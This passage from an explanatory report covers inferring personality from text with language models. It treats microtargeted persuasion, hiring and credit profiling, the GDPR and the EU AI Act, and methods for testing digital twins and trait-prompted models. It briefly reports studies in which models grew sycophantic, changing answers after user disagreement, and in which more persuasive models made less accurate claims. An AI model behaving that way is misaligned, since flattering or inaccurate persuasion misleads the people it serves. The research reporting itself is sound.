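Even a tiny gain from targeting can matter in a close election or a campaign that reaches millions, and warning people about it may not protect them. In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that people judged political adverts matched to their personality more persuasive, and popup warnings did not remove the advantage. But on the evidence so far, a trait profile adds much less to a model's persuasiveness than a good supply of arguments does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that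 the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a danger even to people who have not been profiled.

### Hiring, credit and clinical decisions

Employers have reason to want personality scores from automated interviews, because applicants can flatter themselves on a questionnaire and trained interviewers are expensive. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues tested a chatbot that asked 130 students and 88 working adults how they had behaved in situations at work. A language model then scored the typed answers zero-shot.

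The model's scores agreed moderately with those of human raters. Adding them to a personality questionnaire also improved predictions of how often people went beyond their duties at work, although the participants reported that behaviour themselves. But the scores did not separate the traits well. If an applicant who writes fluently scores high on every trait, an employer who thinks it is measuring conscientiousness is measuring a general impression. People also wrote much less to the chatbot than others had said to human interviewers, so the model had less text to analyse. None of the participants was competing for a real job, and people who are may answer differently.

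Even a moderately accurate profile can lead an employer to reject many applicants unfairly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer rejects everyone whose inferred conscientiousness is below average. If the inferred scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the real trait, the employer rejects about 185 of the 500 applicants who are actually above average. The errors may also fall more heavily on some groups, such as dialect speakers, since models in Bui and colleagues' experiment associated dialect with sloppiness. If many employers buy the same tool, they could all reject the same applicants.

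Profiling people for credit and insurance raises similar problems. In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer discounts to new drivers whose Facebook posts suggested they were conscientious. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch. Ruth might drive safely and still miss such a discount because she often uses exclamation marks.

In a clinic, a falsely high score for a psychological problem could put a misleading label in a patient's medical record, and a falsely low one could delay treatment. Clinicians can reduce these risks by treating the score as a reason to ask questions, but only if they know how unreliable it is.

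### Profiling under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Estimating Ruth's conscientiousness from her posts meets this definition. An organisation that does this needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't outweigh. This requirement applies even though her posts are public. She can ask for a copy of the score, have inaccurate data corrected and object to the profiling. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the organisation must stop when she objects.

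Article 9 restricts "special categories" of data much more tightly. These include health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not personality. An extraversion score on its own is therefore probably ordinary personal data, while a depression score is health data. Neuroticism is harder to classify. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. An employer might treat a very high neuroticism score as a sign of mental illness, and Article 9 may well apply to any organisation that uses the score that way.

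Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Automatic rejection for a job or a loan can qualify. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

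Article 22 of the GDPR may apply to a vendor even if its customer makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a personality score that an employer follows almost every time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several parts of the GDPR, including Article 22.

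### Consent and other people's messages

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific and freely given. A job applicant who expects to be rejected for refusing a personality assessment isn't consenting freely, so employers can rarely rely on consent. Consent to one use also doesn't cover every later use. For example, someone who agrees to have their posts displayed on a forum has not agreed to a personality test based on those posts.

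Ruth can't consent on Joan's behalf. If Ruth uploads ten years of email to build a digital twin, about half of the text may be other people's, including Joan's. The software could profile Joan without her knowledge, and the twin might reveal what she told Ruth in confidence. The Cambridge Analytica case involved the same problem on a larger scale, since one person's permission gave access to other people's data.

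The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption may cover Ruth if she runs a program on her own computer for her own use, but it doesn't cover a company that processes the archive for her. A company that decides how to use Joan's messages needs its own legal ground and must normally inform her, although Article 14 makes an exception if that would take disproportionate effort.

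Deleting correspondents' messages and quoted text before the analysis avoids much of the trouble and also helps accuracy. But the writer's own sentences can still reveal things about other people. When Ruth writes to Joan, "I'm so sorry about your diagnosis," she reveals something about Joan's health.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act regulates particular uses of AI, and it mentions personality in several places. The table lists the rules most relevant to trait inference.

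| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting certain vulnerabilities | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(c) | Ban on social scoring, including scores from inferred personality characteristics, that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(d) | Ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
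| Article 5(1)(f) | Ban on inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Duty to make sure people know that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III | Duties for high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |

The manipulation ban covers only subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An advert that offers introverts a quiet puzzle game clearly falls outside it. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and social or economic situation, but not a trait such as neuroticism. A gambling company that targeted impulsive people could still break the manipulation ban if its methods were deceptive and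 did enough harm.

The EU has a separate, stricter law for political advertising. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has allowed online political advertisers to target people using personal data only if the advertisers collected the data from those people and got their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use special-category data. Cambridge Analytica's use of data about app users' friends would break these rules.

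The emotion rules do not appear to cover ordinary text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't repeat that condition, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines apply it there too and treat the analysis of written content as outside the ban. Typing rhythm does count as biometric data, so the ban would cover a tool that infers Joan's anger from how she types, but not one that infers it from what her emails say. The guidelines don't bind courts. A lasting trait isn't an emotion, so a Big Five score would probably fall outside the ban even if it came from a recording.

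Annex III of the EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assigns work based on personal traits, which brings heavier duties. Listed systems that pose little risk can be exempt, but not if they profile people. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight, and employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system.

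These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act to delay them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. For hiring and other stand-alone high-risk systems, they now start on 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The bans already in force and the GDPR still apply, so employers are not free to reject people by algorithm in the meantime.

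The amendment also lets more organisations use special-category data, under strict safeguards, to find and correct bias. Without data on ethnic origin, for example, an employer would struggle to check whether a tool gives one group lower scores than another.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no single federal law that matches the GDPR, so protection depends heavily on where someone lives. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, any inference used to build a profile of someone's characteristics or "psychological trends" is personal information, so Californians can ask a business covered by the law for the personality scores it has inferred about them. The Act also treats the contents of emails and text messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, which gives some protection to correspondents like Joan.

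Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the state's discrimination law applies to automated hiring systems, explicitly including tools that measure personality traits or analyse word choice in online interviews. Separate privacy rules will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, to notify people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

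In Illinois, a law in force since 1 January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell people when AI plays a part in employment decisions. An older Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses an applicant's video interview, but it doesn't cover typed answers to a chatbot.

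## What would show that a profile made an imitation more faithful?

Suppose a model given Ruth's inferred profile correctly predicts 70 of her next 100 survey answers. That result alone doesn't show that the profile helped. The model might have got 68 right without a profile and 69 with another person's, and Ruth herself might repeat only 80 of her answers if she retook the survey. A sound test makes all four measurements for many people.

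| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The model with the person's profile | Gives the result to be explained |
| The same model without the profile | Measures what the profile adds |
| The same model with another person's profile | Checks whether it matters whose profile it is |
| The average or most common answer for everybody | Measures how well a guess does without information about the individual |
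| The person's own answers on a retest | Estimates how predictable the person is |

Such a test suits answers and choices. Whether an imitation sounds like Ruth is a question for people who know her.

### Answers the model has not seen

The test must use behaviour that played no part in building the profile. If the profile came from a person's answers to a questionnaire, a model that gives the same answers may only be copying them from the profile.

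In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults using two-hour interviews and surveys. They tested the simulations partly on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. To avoid testing a simulation on answers it had already been given, they checked all 54,694 pairings of an interview question with a survey question for overlap, and dropped 27 survey questions as a result. When a simulation was given someone's Big Five answers, they removed every answer about the trait it had to predict.

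An experiment may also have appeared in a model's training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option is preselected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. A test should therefore include new material.

### Without the profile, and with someone else's

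The prompts with and without the profile should otherwise be identical. In *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, for example, Stojanov (2026) gave GPT-4o people's demographic details in both conditions and their Big Five scores in only one.

Peng and colleagues also ran a version with no personal information, in which every twin got the same prompt. Its accuracy was 0.734, compared with 0.748 for twins that had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The responses of the twins with personal information were closer to those of the version without it (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

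Giving the model another person's profile as a control can mislead. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that sorted news articles into 15 categories using six articles from a user's history. They then replaced those six articles in several ways.

| History the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 78.4% |
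| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The usual comparison, between a user's own history and a random user's, overstates how much the user's own history helps. The difference is about 10 points, but most of it arose because irrelevant articles made the results worse than having no history. The user's own history added only 2.3 points compared with a model trained to work without one, and 0.9 compared with other people's matched articles. For users who were not in the training data, the advantage over a similar user's history was 0.65 points, with a 95% range from −1.1 to 2.2.

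The same problem that arises with news categories can arise with a trait profile. If a developer replaces Ruth's whole profile with that of a 20-year-old student, the model's answers may get worse because of the student's age. A better control keeps Ruth's age and job and replaces only her trait scores. For profiles made of records of past behaviour, *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes controls that match each of the person's records with three similar ones from other users and reject poor matches.

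Researchers also need repeated runs to confirm a small gain. When Romanova and colleagues trained one version of their model twice with the same settings, the two runs differed in accuracy by one point.

### Why guessing the average looks good

The invented table below shows the extraversion scores of five members of the allotment society, along with two programs' predictions of those scores. One program predicts the group's average for everyone. The other ranks the members in the correct order but rates them all too high.

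| Member | True score | Average for everybody | Program that ranks people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Ruth | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Amina | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Tom | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Peter | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | **0.68** | **0.80** |

The program that ignores individuals has the lower error. Its predictions don't vary, so their correlation with the true scores is undefined, and researchers usually count it as zero. The other program's correlation is almost 1, and subtracting 0.8 from each of its predictions would reduce its error to about 0.12.

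Accuracy and correlation can diverge in real results too. On a question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues found that using full personal data instead of demographic details alone raised the correlation between twins and humans from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A test should therefore report both error and correlation, and compare each with a baseline that uses no information about the person.

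The table shows such baselines for the study by Park and colleagues. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. In the economic games, people divided real money or decided whether to cooperate.

| Prediction | Survey answers correct | Error on Big Five (1-to-5 scale) | Error in economic games (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
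| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Model with an interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Against random answers, the model with demographic details looks impressive. Against the most common or average answer, it has almost no advantage.

Agreement within one person is easier to get than agreement across people. The interview simulations' Big Five scores correlated at 0.83 with people's actual scores when the researchers compared the five scores within each person, but at only 0.56 when they compared people on one trait at a time. Even simulations with only demographic details reached 0.73 within persons. The correlation across people is therefore the better test of whether a profile distinguishes a person from others.

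### The person's own consistency as a ceiling

Because people don't always repeat their own answers, researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches ÷ share of answers the person repeats on a retest

For the interview simulations, this gives 69.4 ÷ 79.5 = 0.87. That sounds close to perfect, but always choosing the most common answer gives 59.3 ÷ 79.5 = 0.75. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and the retest the model covers:

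share of gap closed = (69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

The interviews thus took the model halfway from a guess that ignores the individual to the person's own consistency.

Twin-2K-500, the public dataset behind the twins of Peng and colleagues, shows why the baseline matters. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that the dataset's original twins were 71.7% accurate, about 87.7% of the retest benchmark. Peng and colleagues point out that the original test did not compare these twins with simpler ones given only demographic details, so the 87.7% doesn't show how much the personal data contributed.

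Retest consistency isn't a strict upper limit either. Suppose Ruth says yes to a question 80% of the time, depending on her mood. The probability that her answers on two occasions match is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that always says yes for her is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68 = 1.18. The score exceeds 1 because the model's answers lack her random variation, so it isn't evidence that the model can predict Ruth's answers better than she can.

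The ceiling also depends on the time between the two tests. Over a few weeks, people may remember their first answers, and their circumstances change little. Park and colleagues found that 108 of 131 survey questions had higher consistency over two weeks than the reliability other researchers had estimated from interviews about two years apart. A twin that has to match Ruth's answers next year should be compared with a retest after a year.

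### Errors at the ends of the scale

An average error doesn't show whether a program is more accurate for some people than for others. In the invented table, the program that gives everybody 3.2 is exactly right about Amina and misses Joan and Peter by 1.2 each. Researchers can detect such differences by calculating the error separately for people with low, middling and high true scores.

Zhang and Ma instead calculated how a twin's error, its answer minus the human's, changes as the human's answer rises. The slope of that relation is

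slope = correlation × (spread of twins' answers ÷ spread of humans' answers) − 1

where spread is the standard deviation. Perfect twins have a slope of 0, and twins that all give the same answer have a slope of −1. If twins' answers correlate with humans' at 0.2 and vary 80% as much, the slope is −0.84. Such twins are almost as bad at the extremes as a constant guess.

Models sometimes err toward the low end of the scale. In the interview study by Zhu and colleagues, about 400 of the 518 people gave themselves a 4 or 5 for having an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 mini and a Llama model each gave those scores to fewer than 100.

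A model that makes larger errors at the extremes may still have learned something. On a bell curve, people in the lowest quarter score an average of 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. If a tool's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with people's scores and are properly shrunk toward the mean, it will place this group only 0.4² × 1.27 = 0.20 standard deviations below the mean. That misses most of the difference but is slightly better than guessing the mean for everyone. The errors in each part of the scale should therefore also be compared with those of a baseline that uses no information about the person.

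### A worked case: 125 Facebook users

The digital-twin study that Di Cursi and colleagues published in November 2026 includes several of these comparisons. The researchers selected the 125 users with at least 25 posts in the part of the myPersonality data that is still public. They joined each user's posts into one document, typically about 870 words long. GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) answered Soto and John's 60-item questionnaire in the role of each user, and the researchers converted the answers into Big Five scores. They tried putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt and using a separate prompt for each item.

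The users' true scores came from a different questionnaire than Soto and John's, which appeared in 2017, five years after the myPersonality app closed. Even a perfect imitation would therefore show some error, and there is no retest to estimate how much.

As one baseline, the models answered without seeing any posts. Another baseline drew random scores from population norms, based on more than 130,000 people who took an online questionnaire around 2000. The last column of the table adds an estimate of the error from giving every user the sample's average score. This estimate is 0.80 times the standard deviation, assuming scores are normally distributed.

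| Trait and model | With posts | Without posts | Random draws from norms | Sample average for everybody (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4, item by item | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Openness, Gemma, item by item | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4, item by item | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness, Llama, one prompt | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma, one prompt | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

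With posts, every model in the table beat the random draws, but random draws are easy to beat. If they follow the same bell curve as the real scores, they miss by about 41% more than guessing the average for everyone would. None of the models clearly beat the estimated error from guessing the sample average. A developer wouldn't know that average in advance, but a model that does no better than guessing it has not been shown to infer anything about individuals.

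The posts reduced the error in some cases, with the largest drop for Llama on agreeableness. But when the study left out the posts, it also told the model to answer about itself instead of acting as a digital twin, so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction. The study did not test the model with another user's posts under the same instruction, which would have separated the two effects.

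GPT-4's openness result looks weaker still when the users are divided by their true scores. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. For the lowest quarter, it did worse than the random draws. The median openness score was high, at 4.25. A program that gave everyone 4.6 would have errors of roughly 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for the same three groups, so GPT-4 may have done little more than rate nearly everyone as very open.

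Correlations would help settle this, but Di Cursi and colleagues didn't report any. They argue that correlations can look poor when scores are bunched together and predictions vary little, even if the errors are small. That justifies reporting error as well, but not leaving out correlation, because a test of individuality needs to detect predictions that vary little. Each outer quarter also contains only about 31 people.

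The researchers consider GPT-4's agreeableness scores the most convincing result from posts. When GPT-4 answered the whole questionnaire in one prompt, its error was comparable to that of the random draws and lower than when it had no posts, especially for the least agreeable users. Llama and Mistral showed partial signs of a similar result on conscientiousness.

When given people's true Big Five scores and no posts, GPT-4 had lower errors than the population baselines for extraversion and neuroticism in all three parts of the scale. Its results for the other traits were less consistent. The small models did well in the middle of the scale but stayed close to the baselines at one or both ends. This condition deliberately breaks the rule about unseen answers, since Ruth's extraversion score already shows roughly how she rated herself on being outgoing. It tests whether a model can use a profile,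 not whether the profile predicts anything else she does.

Longer texts did not reliably reduce error. For the six users with the longest texts, the researchers gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of each text and measured the error each time. Some errors fell, others stayed flat, and some for neuroticism rose. GPT-4's errors varied less than those of the small models, which the researchers compared on a single user's text. Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few to establish a general rule about length, although Zhu and colleagues also found that adding text beyond a certain point helped little.

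The results come from one set of old Facebook posts and from models that are now outdated, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better. Park and colleagues' study supports this. With the same interviews but a somewhat different prompt, GPT-4o missed people's Big Five scores by 0.67 on average, slightly worse than the 0.65 from guessing the sample average, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed by 0.57. However, those interviews averaged about 6,500 words, more than seven times as much text as the typical Facebook user supplied in the other study.

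## How is a trait profile written into a prompt, and does the model act on it?

Language models are good at describing themselves in line with a trait profile. Their choices match the profile less reliably, and when they do, they often exaggerate the traits. Some of the trouble comes from how the developer writes the scores into the prompt.

### Four ways to write a profile

The table shows the main options, using Ruth's extraversion score.

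| Form | What the prompt might contain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Raw number | "Extraversion: 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5" | The model has to work out how unusual 2.67 is |
| Graded adjectives | "You are a bit quiet and a bit unsociable" | Few levels |
| Questionnaire answers | "Is outgoing, sociable: 2. Tends to be quiet: 5" | Long, and easy to copy from |
| Character sketch | "You would rather dig all afternoon than pour the tea" | Whoever writes it adds details |

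*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) includes a typical prompt that uses numeric scores. The prompt gives the score for one trait, explains what low and high scores mean, and tells the model not to mention the trait, so that the personality has to show in how it answers.

The best-known scheme for describing traits with adjectives comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). It uses 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative", and adds qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels per trait.

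Numbers may work slightly better. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same profiles in both forms. The error between the assigned scores and the model's test scores was about 12% lower with numeric profiles. The format made almost no difference to the decisions the model wrote.

### What adjectives leave out

*LMLPA* (2024) has a simpler scheme with five steps, which makes it easy to follow one score through. A developer could divide the 1-to-5 scale into five equal bins:

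| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1.79 | very unsociable |
| 1.80 to 2.59 | a bit unsociable |
| 2.60 to 3.39 | neither sociable nor unsociable |
| 3.40 to 4.19 | a bit sociable |
| 4.20 to 5.00 | very sociable |

Ruth's score of 2.67 falls in the middle bin, as would a score of 3.35. If one of her twelve answers had scored one point lower, her score would be 2.58 and the prompt would describe her as a bit unsociable.

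The middle bin is also misleading, because about three quarters of adults score higher than Ruth. If the developer instead chose bins that each held a fifth of the population, she would again be "a bit unsociable". Neither choice is wrong, but the model receives only the resulting words.

The scheme applies the same step to every adjective for a trait, so the prompt would also call Ruth neither energetic nor unenergetic. Her facet scores for sociability (1.75), assertiveness (2.50) and energy (3.75), sorted into the same bins, make her very unsociable, a bit unassertive and a bit energetic, so the prompt is wrong about all three. A prompt that gave only her overall score of 2.67 would at least avoid describing her energy incorrectly.

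Sorting scores into five bins loses little information across a whole population. If scores follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Soto and John found, the binned scores correlate with the exact ones at about 0.95. Splitting people into "high" and "low" at the middle lowers the correlation to 0.80.

Adjective lists can also cause mistakes. *LMLPA* lists "calm" and "relaxed" at the positive end of neuroticism. A developer who matched high neuroticism scores with the positive adjectives would tell the model that Joan, who is anxious, is very relaxed.

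### Models describe themselves as instructed

Serapio-García and colleagues assigned models each of the nine trait levels, then gave them a 300-item questionnaire. For eleven of twelve models, the rank correlation between the assigned level and the resulting score averaged at least 0.80 across the traits. When the level of one trait was changed, scores on the others mostly stayed the same. Newer models also match their assigned traits well. In tests by Weatherhead and colleagues, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the assigned Big Five scores accounted for 79% to 96% of the variation in the questionnaire scores.

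In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play real people, based on their profiles, and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. Its scores agreed very closely with the person's own, but the agreement became less robust as the roles grew more complex. Adding demographic details changed the agreement for some traits, but also made the emulated scores better at predicting outcomes outside the questionnaire.

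GPT-4's answers were also more internally consistent than those of the people it was playing, which is an error in an imitation. Ruth gives a low rating to being outgoing and a high one to being full of energy because she really is a mixture. A model given only her overall score has no basis for answering the two differently. Losing these quirks raises alpha, the measure of internal consistency, and so makes the scale look more reliable. For a scale of twelve statements, an alpha of 0.84 implies that the statements correlate with each other at about 0.30 on average, while an alpha of 0.97 implies about 0.73.

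The five traits were also more sharply separated in GPT-4's answers than in human ones. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) calls this structure unrealistically pure, since real people's traits overlap.

Good questionnaire results are partly circular in any case, since the model only has to repeat what the prompt told it.

### Behaviour follows less reliably

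Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. The twelve models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks measured:

- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards a model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- social bias, by whether it paired names typical of one group with good words and names typical of another with bad words
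- honesty, by whether its stated confidence matched its accuracy and held steady on review
- sycophancy, by whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed

In the first tests, which gave the models no trait persona, only about 24% of the links between a self-described trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was an exception, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

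They then told the models to be agreeable, which should increase sycophancy, or self-controlled, which should reduce risk-taking. To measure the effect, they calculated how well a score revealed whether a model had been given the persona. In this kind of analysis, called logistic regression, a coefficient *b* means that

odds of the persona being present multiply by eᵇ for each standard deviation of the score

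For self-described agreeableness, *b* was 3.95, so each standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, *b* was 0.03, so each standard deviation multiplied the odds by 1.03. The persona showed clearly in the questionnaire answers but barely in the behaviour. The self-control persona had no reliable effect on risk-taking either.

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, object that these personas were single-sentence descriptions, and that even in people, such traits correlate with behavior on these tasks at only about 0.10 to 0.20. At those correlations, a persona that raised agreeableness by two standard deviations would be expected to raise sycophancy by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Han and colleagues tried three ways of wording the persona, and their coefficients for sycophancy ran from −0.05 to 0.32. The largest corresponds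 to a shift of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is about what the human data would predict.

The experiment shows that a short persona changes a model's self-description far more than its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that models' behaviour responds less than a person's would. It can't show whether Ruth's profile would make a model choose as Ruth does, because the personas did not represent real people.

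### A round trip through a life story

Wigler and colleagues tested whether a much richer profile would carry through into long pieces of writing. They used data from 290 real people who had completed a questionnaire for HEXACO, a six-trait model that resembles the Big Five but adds honesty-humility. The test had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's 60 answers, their trait scores, nine further scores and some biographical facts into a character sketch of about 1,000 words.
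2. GPT-4.1 played that character in a life-story interview with 24 questions, producing about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the questionnaire for its narrator.

For 248 participants, the researchers also compared the invented story with recordings of the person's real conversations. Language models rated ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in both.

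| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another group's retest after 13 days, on a longer questionnaire (median) | 0.89 |
| Real scores and scores recovered from the sketch (average) | 0.88 |
| Real scores and scores recovered from the life story (average) | 0.75 |
| Features of the story and of the person's real conversations (average) | 0.18 |

Recovery from the stories ranged from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion and hardly depended on which leading model wrote the story. The stories did not simply repeat the questionnaire, since a search of 2.3 million words found no sentence that closely copied an item. After biographical details were removed, other models picked the right profile for a story from five options 79% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

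This is good evidence that a detailed profile can shape a long text consistently, but it doesn't show that the text resembles what the person would have said. Nobody asked the 290 people for their own life stories, so there was nothing to compare the invented ones with. The model that writes the stories and the model that scores them may also share stereotypes. If the first gives every introvert a childhood in the library and the second treats libraries as a sign of introversion, the second will recover the original score even if the real introverts grew up differently.

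The study comes closest to testing fidelity in its comparison with real conversations, where the link was weak. Nine of the ten features correlated significantly, at 0.13 to 0.27, and humour did not. Low correlations are partly to be expected, because the conversations lasted three minutes and people were working on a shared task. But even these correlations may overstate the effect of the traits, since the biographical facts in the sketches came from transcripts of the conversations and could account for some of the agreement.

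People who scored higher on emotionality got stories whose mood varied more from one section to the next (a correlation of 0.30), and their own mood varied more between real conversations (0.17).

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Han and colleagues measured choices after a short instruction, while Wigler and colleagues measured traces of personality in prose after a long one. Testing whether profile length explains the difference would require giving the same models short and long profiles of the same people and comparing the models' choices with those people's own.

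### Exaggerated traits and flattened variety

The high recovery rate in the round trip is a reason for caution, because the invented stories probably display personality more plainly than real people do. A real introvert spends most of an interview on things that have nothing to do with introversion. Wigler and colleagues list earlier studies that inferred traits from real people's words, with lower correlations of 0.37 to 0.53.

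A persona can also change behaviour it shouldn't affect. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on mathematics. The model scored 59.8% without a persona, 32.1% when told to be low in conscientiousness and 29.1% when told to be high in neuroticism. Being prone to worry doesn't halve a real person's maths score, so the model acted on the profile but exaggerated its effect.

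Flattened variety looks like the opposite problem: different people come out too much alike. Weatherhead and colleagues found a clear case. They gave 473 British and American adults two dilemmas, one about a restaurant with conflicting reviews and one about a medication questioned in a social media video. Four models then answered as 471 personas, whose profiles gave their demographics, Big Five traits, enjoyment of thinking and tendency to question their first intuition. The table shows some results for three of the models.

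| Behaviour in the written answer | People | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would check the restaurant's hygiene or official records | 14% | 90% | 46% | 72% |
| Would consult regulators or official guidance on the medication | 30% | 70% | 76% | 92% |
| Would consult a qualified professional | 69% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Would ask friends or family about the medication | 29% | 30% | 27% | 86% |
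| Acts on the video's claim without doubting it | 16% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In every run, the models overproduced at least eight of the 15 behaviours by 20 percentage points or more. Careless people, who make up a sixth of the population, were almost absent from the simulations. A twin of someone who believes whatever the video says would probably phone the pharmacist rather than believe it.

The same study included short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long (none). Fewer than 10% of people got full marks, but every Claude Sonnet 4.6 persona did, including those described in their profiles as rarely questioning their intuitions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answers about as often as people did on one of the two tests, but half of its personas still got full marks.

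The models did respond to their profiles, though. In all seven runs, personas with a more reflective profile were more likely to consult regulators, as more reflective people are, but the overall rate of consulting was far too high. Weatherhead and colleagues tested this only for reflectiveness, so it is unclear whether Big Five scores would affect decisions in the same way.

One likely cause is that developers train models to be helpful and careful, which gives them a strong default personality. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5, with no persona, scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. A profile may not shift the model far enough from these defaults. In the round trip, stories written without a profile scored 1.78 points too high on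 honesty-humility. Adding the profile reduced that error by 1.41 points, and the sketches had already made people sound half a point more honest than they had rated themselves.

Demographic details alone don't restore the variety. Carpi and De Vincenzo compared 111 Italian students with two sets of 150 simulated ones from GPT-4 Turbo. The simulated students had more uniform and more flattering personalities. Describing each one's age, gender, studies, housing and work increased the variation somewhat but made the correlations between traits less realistic, with their similarity to the human pattern falling from 0.37 to 0.08.

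### What better prompts and training change

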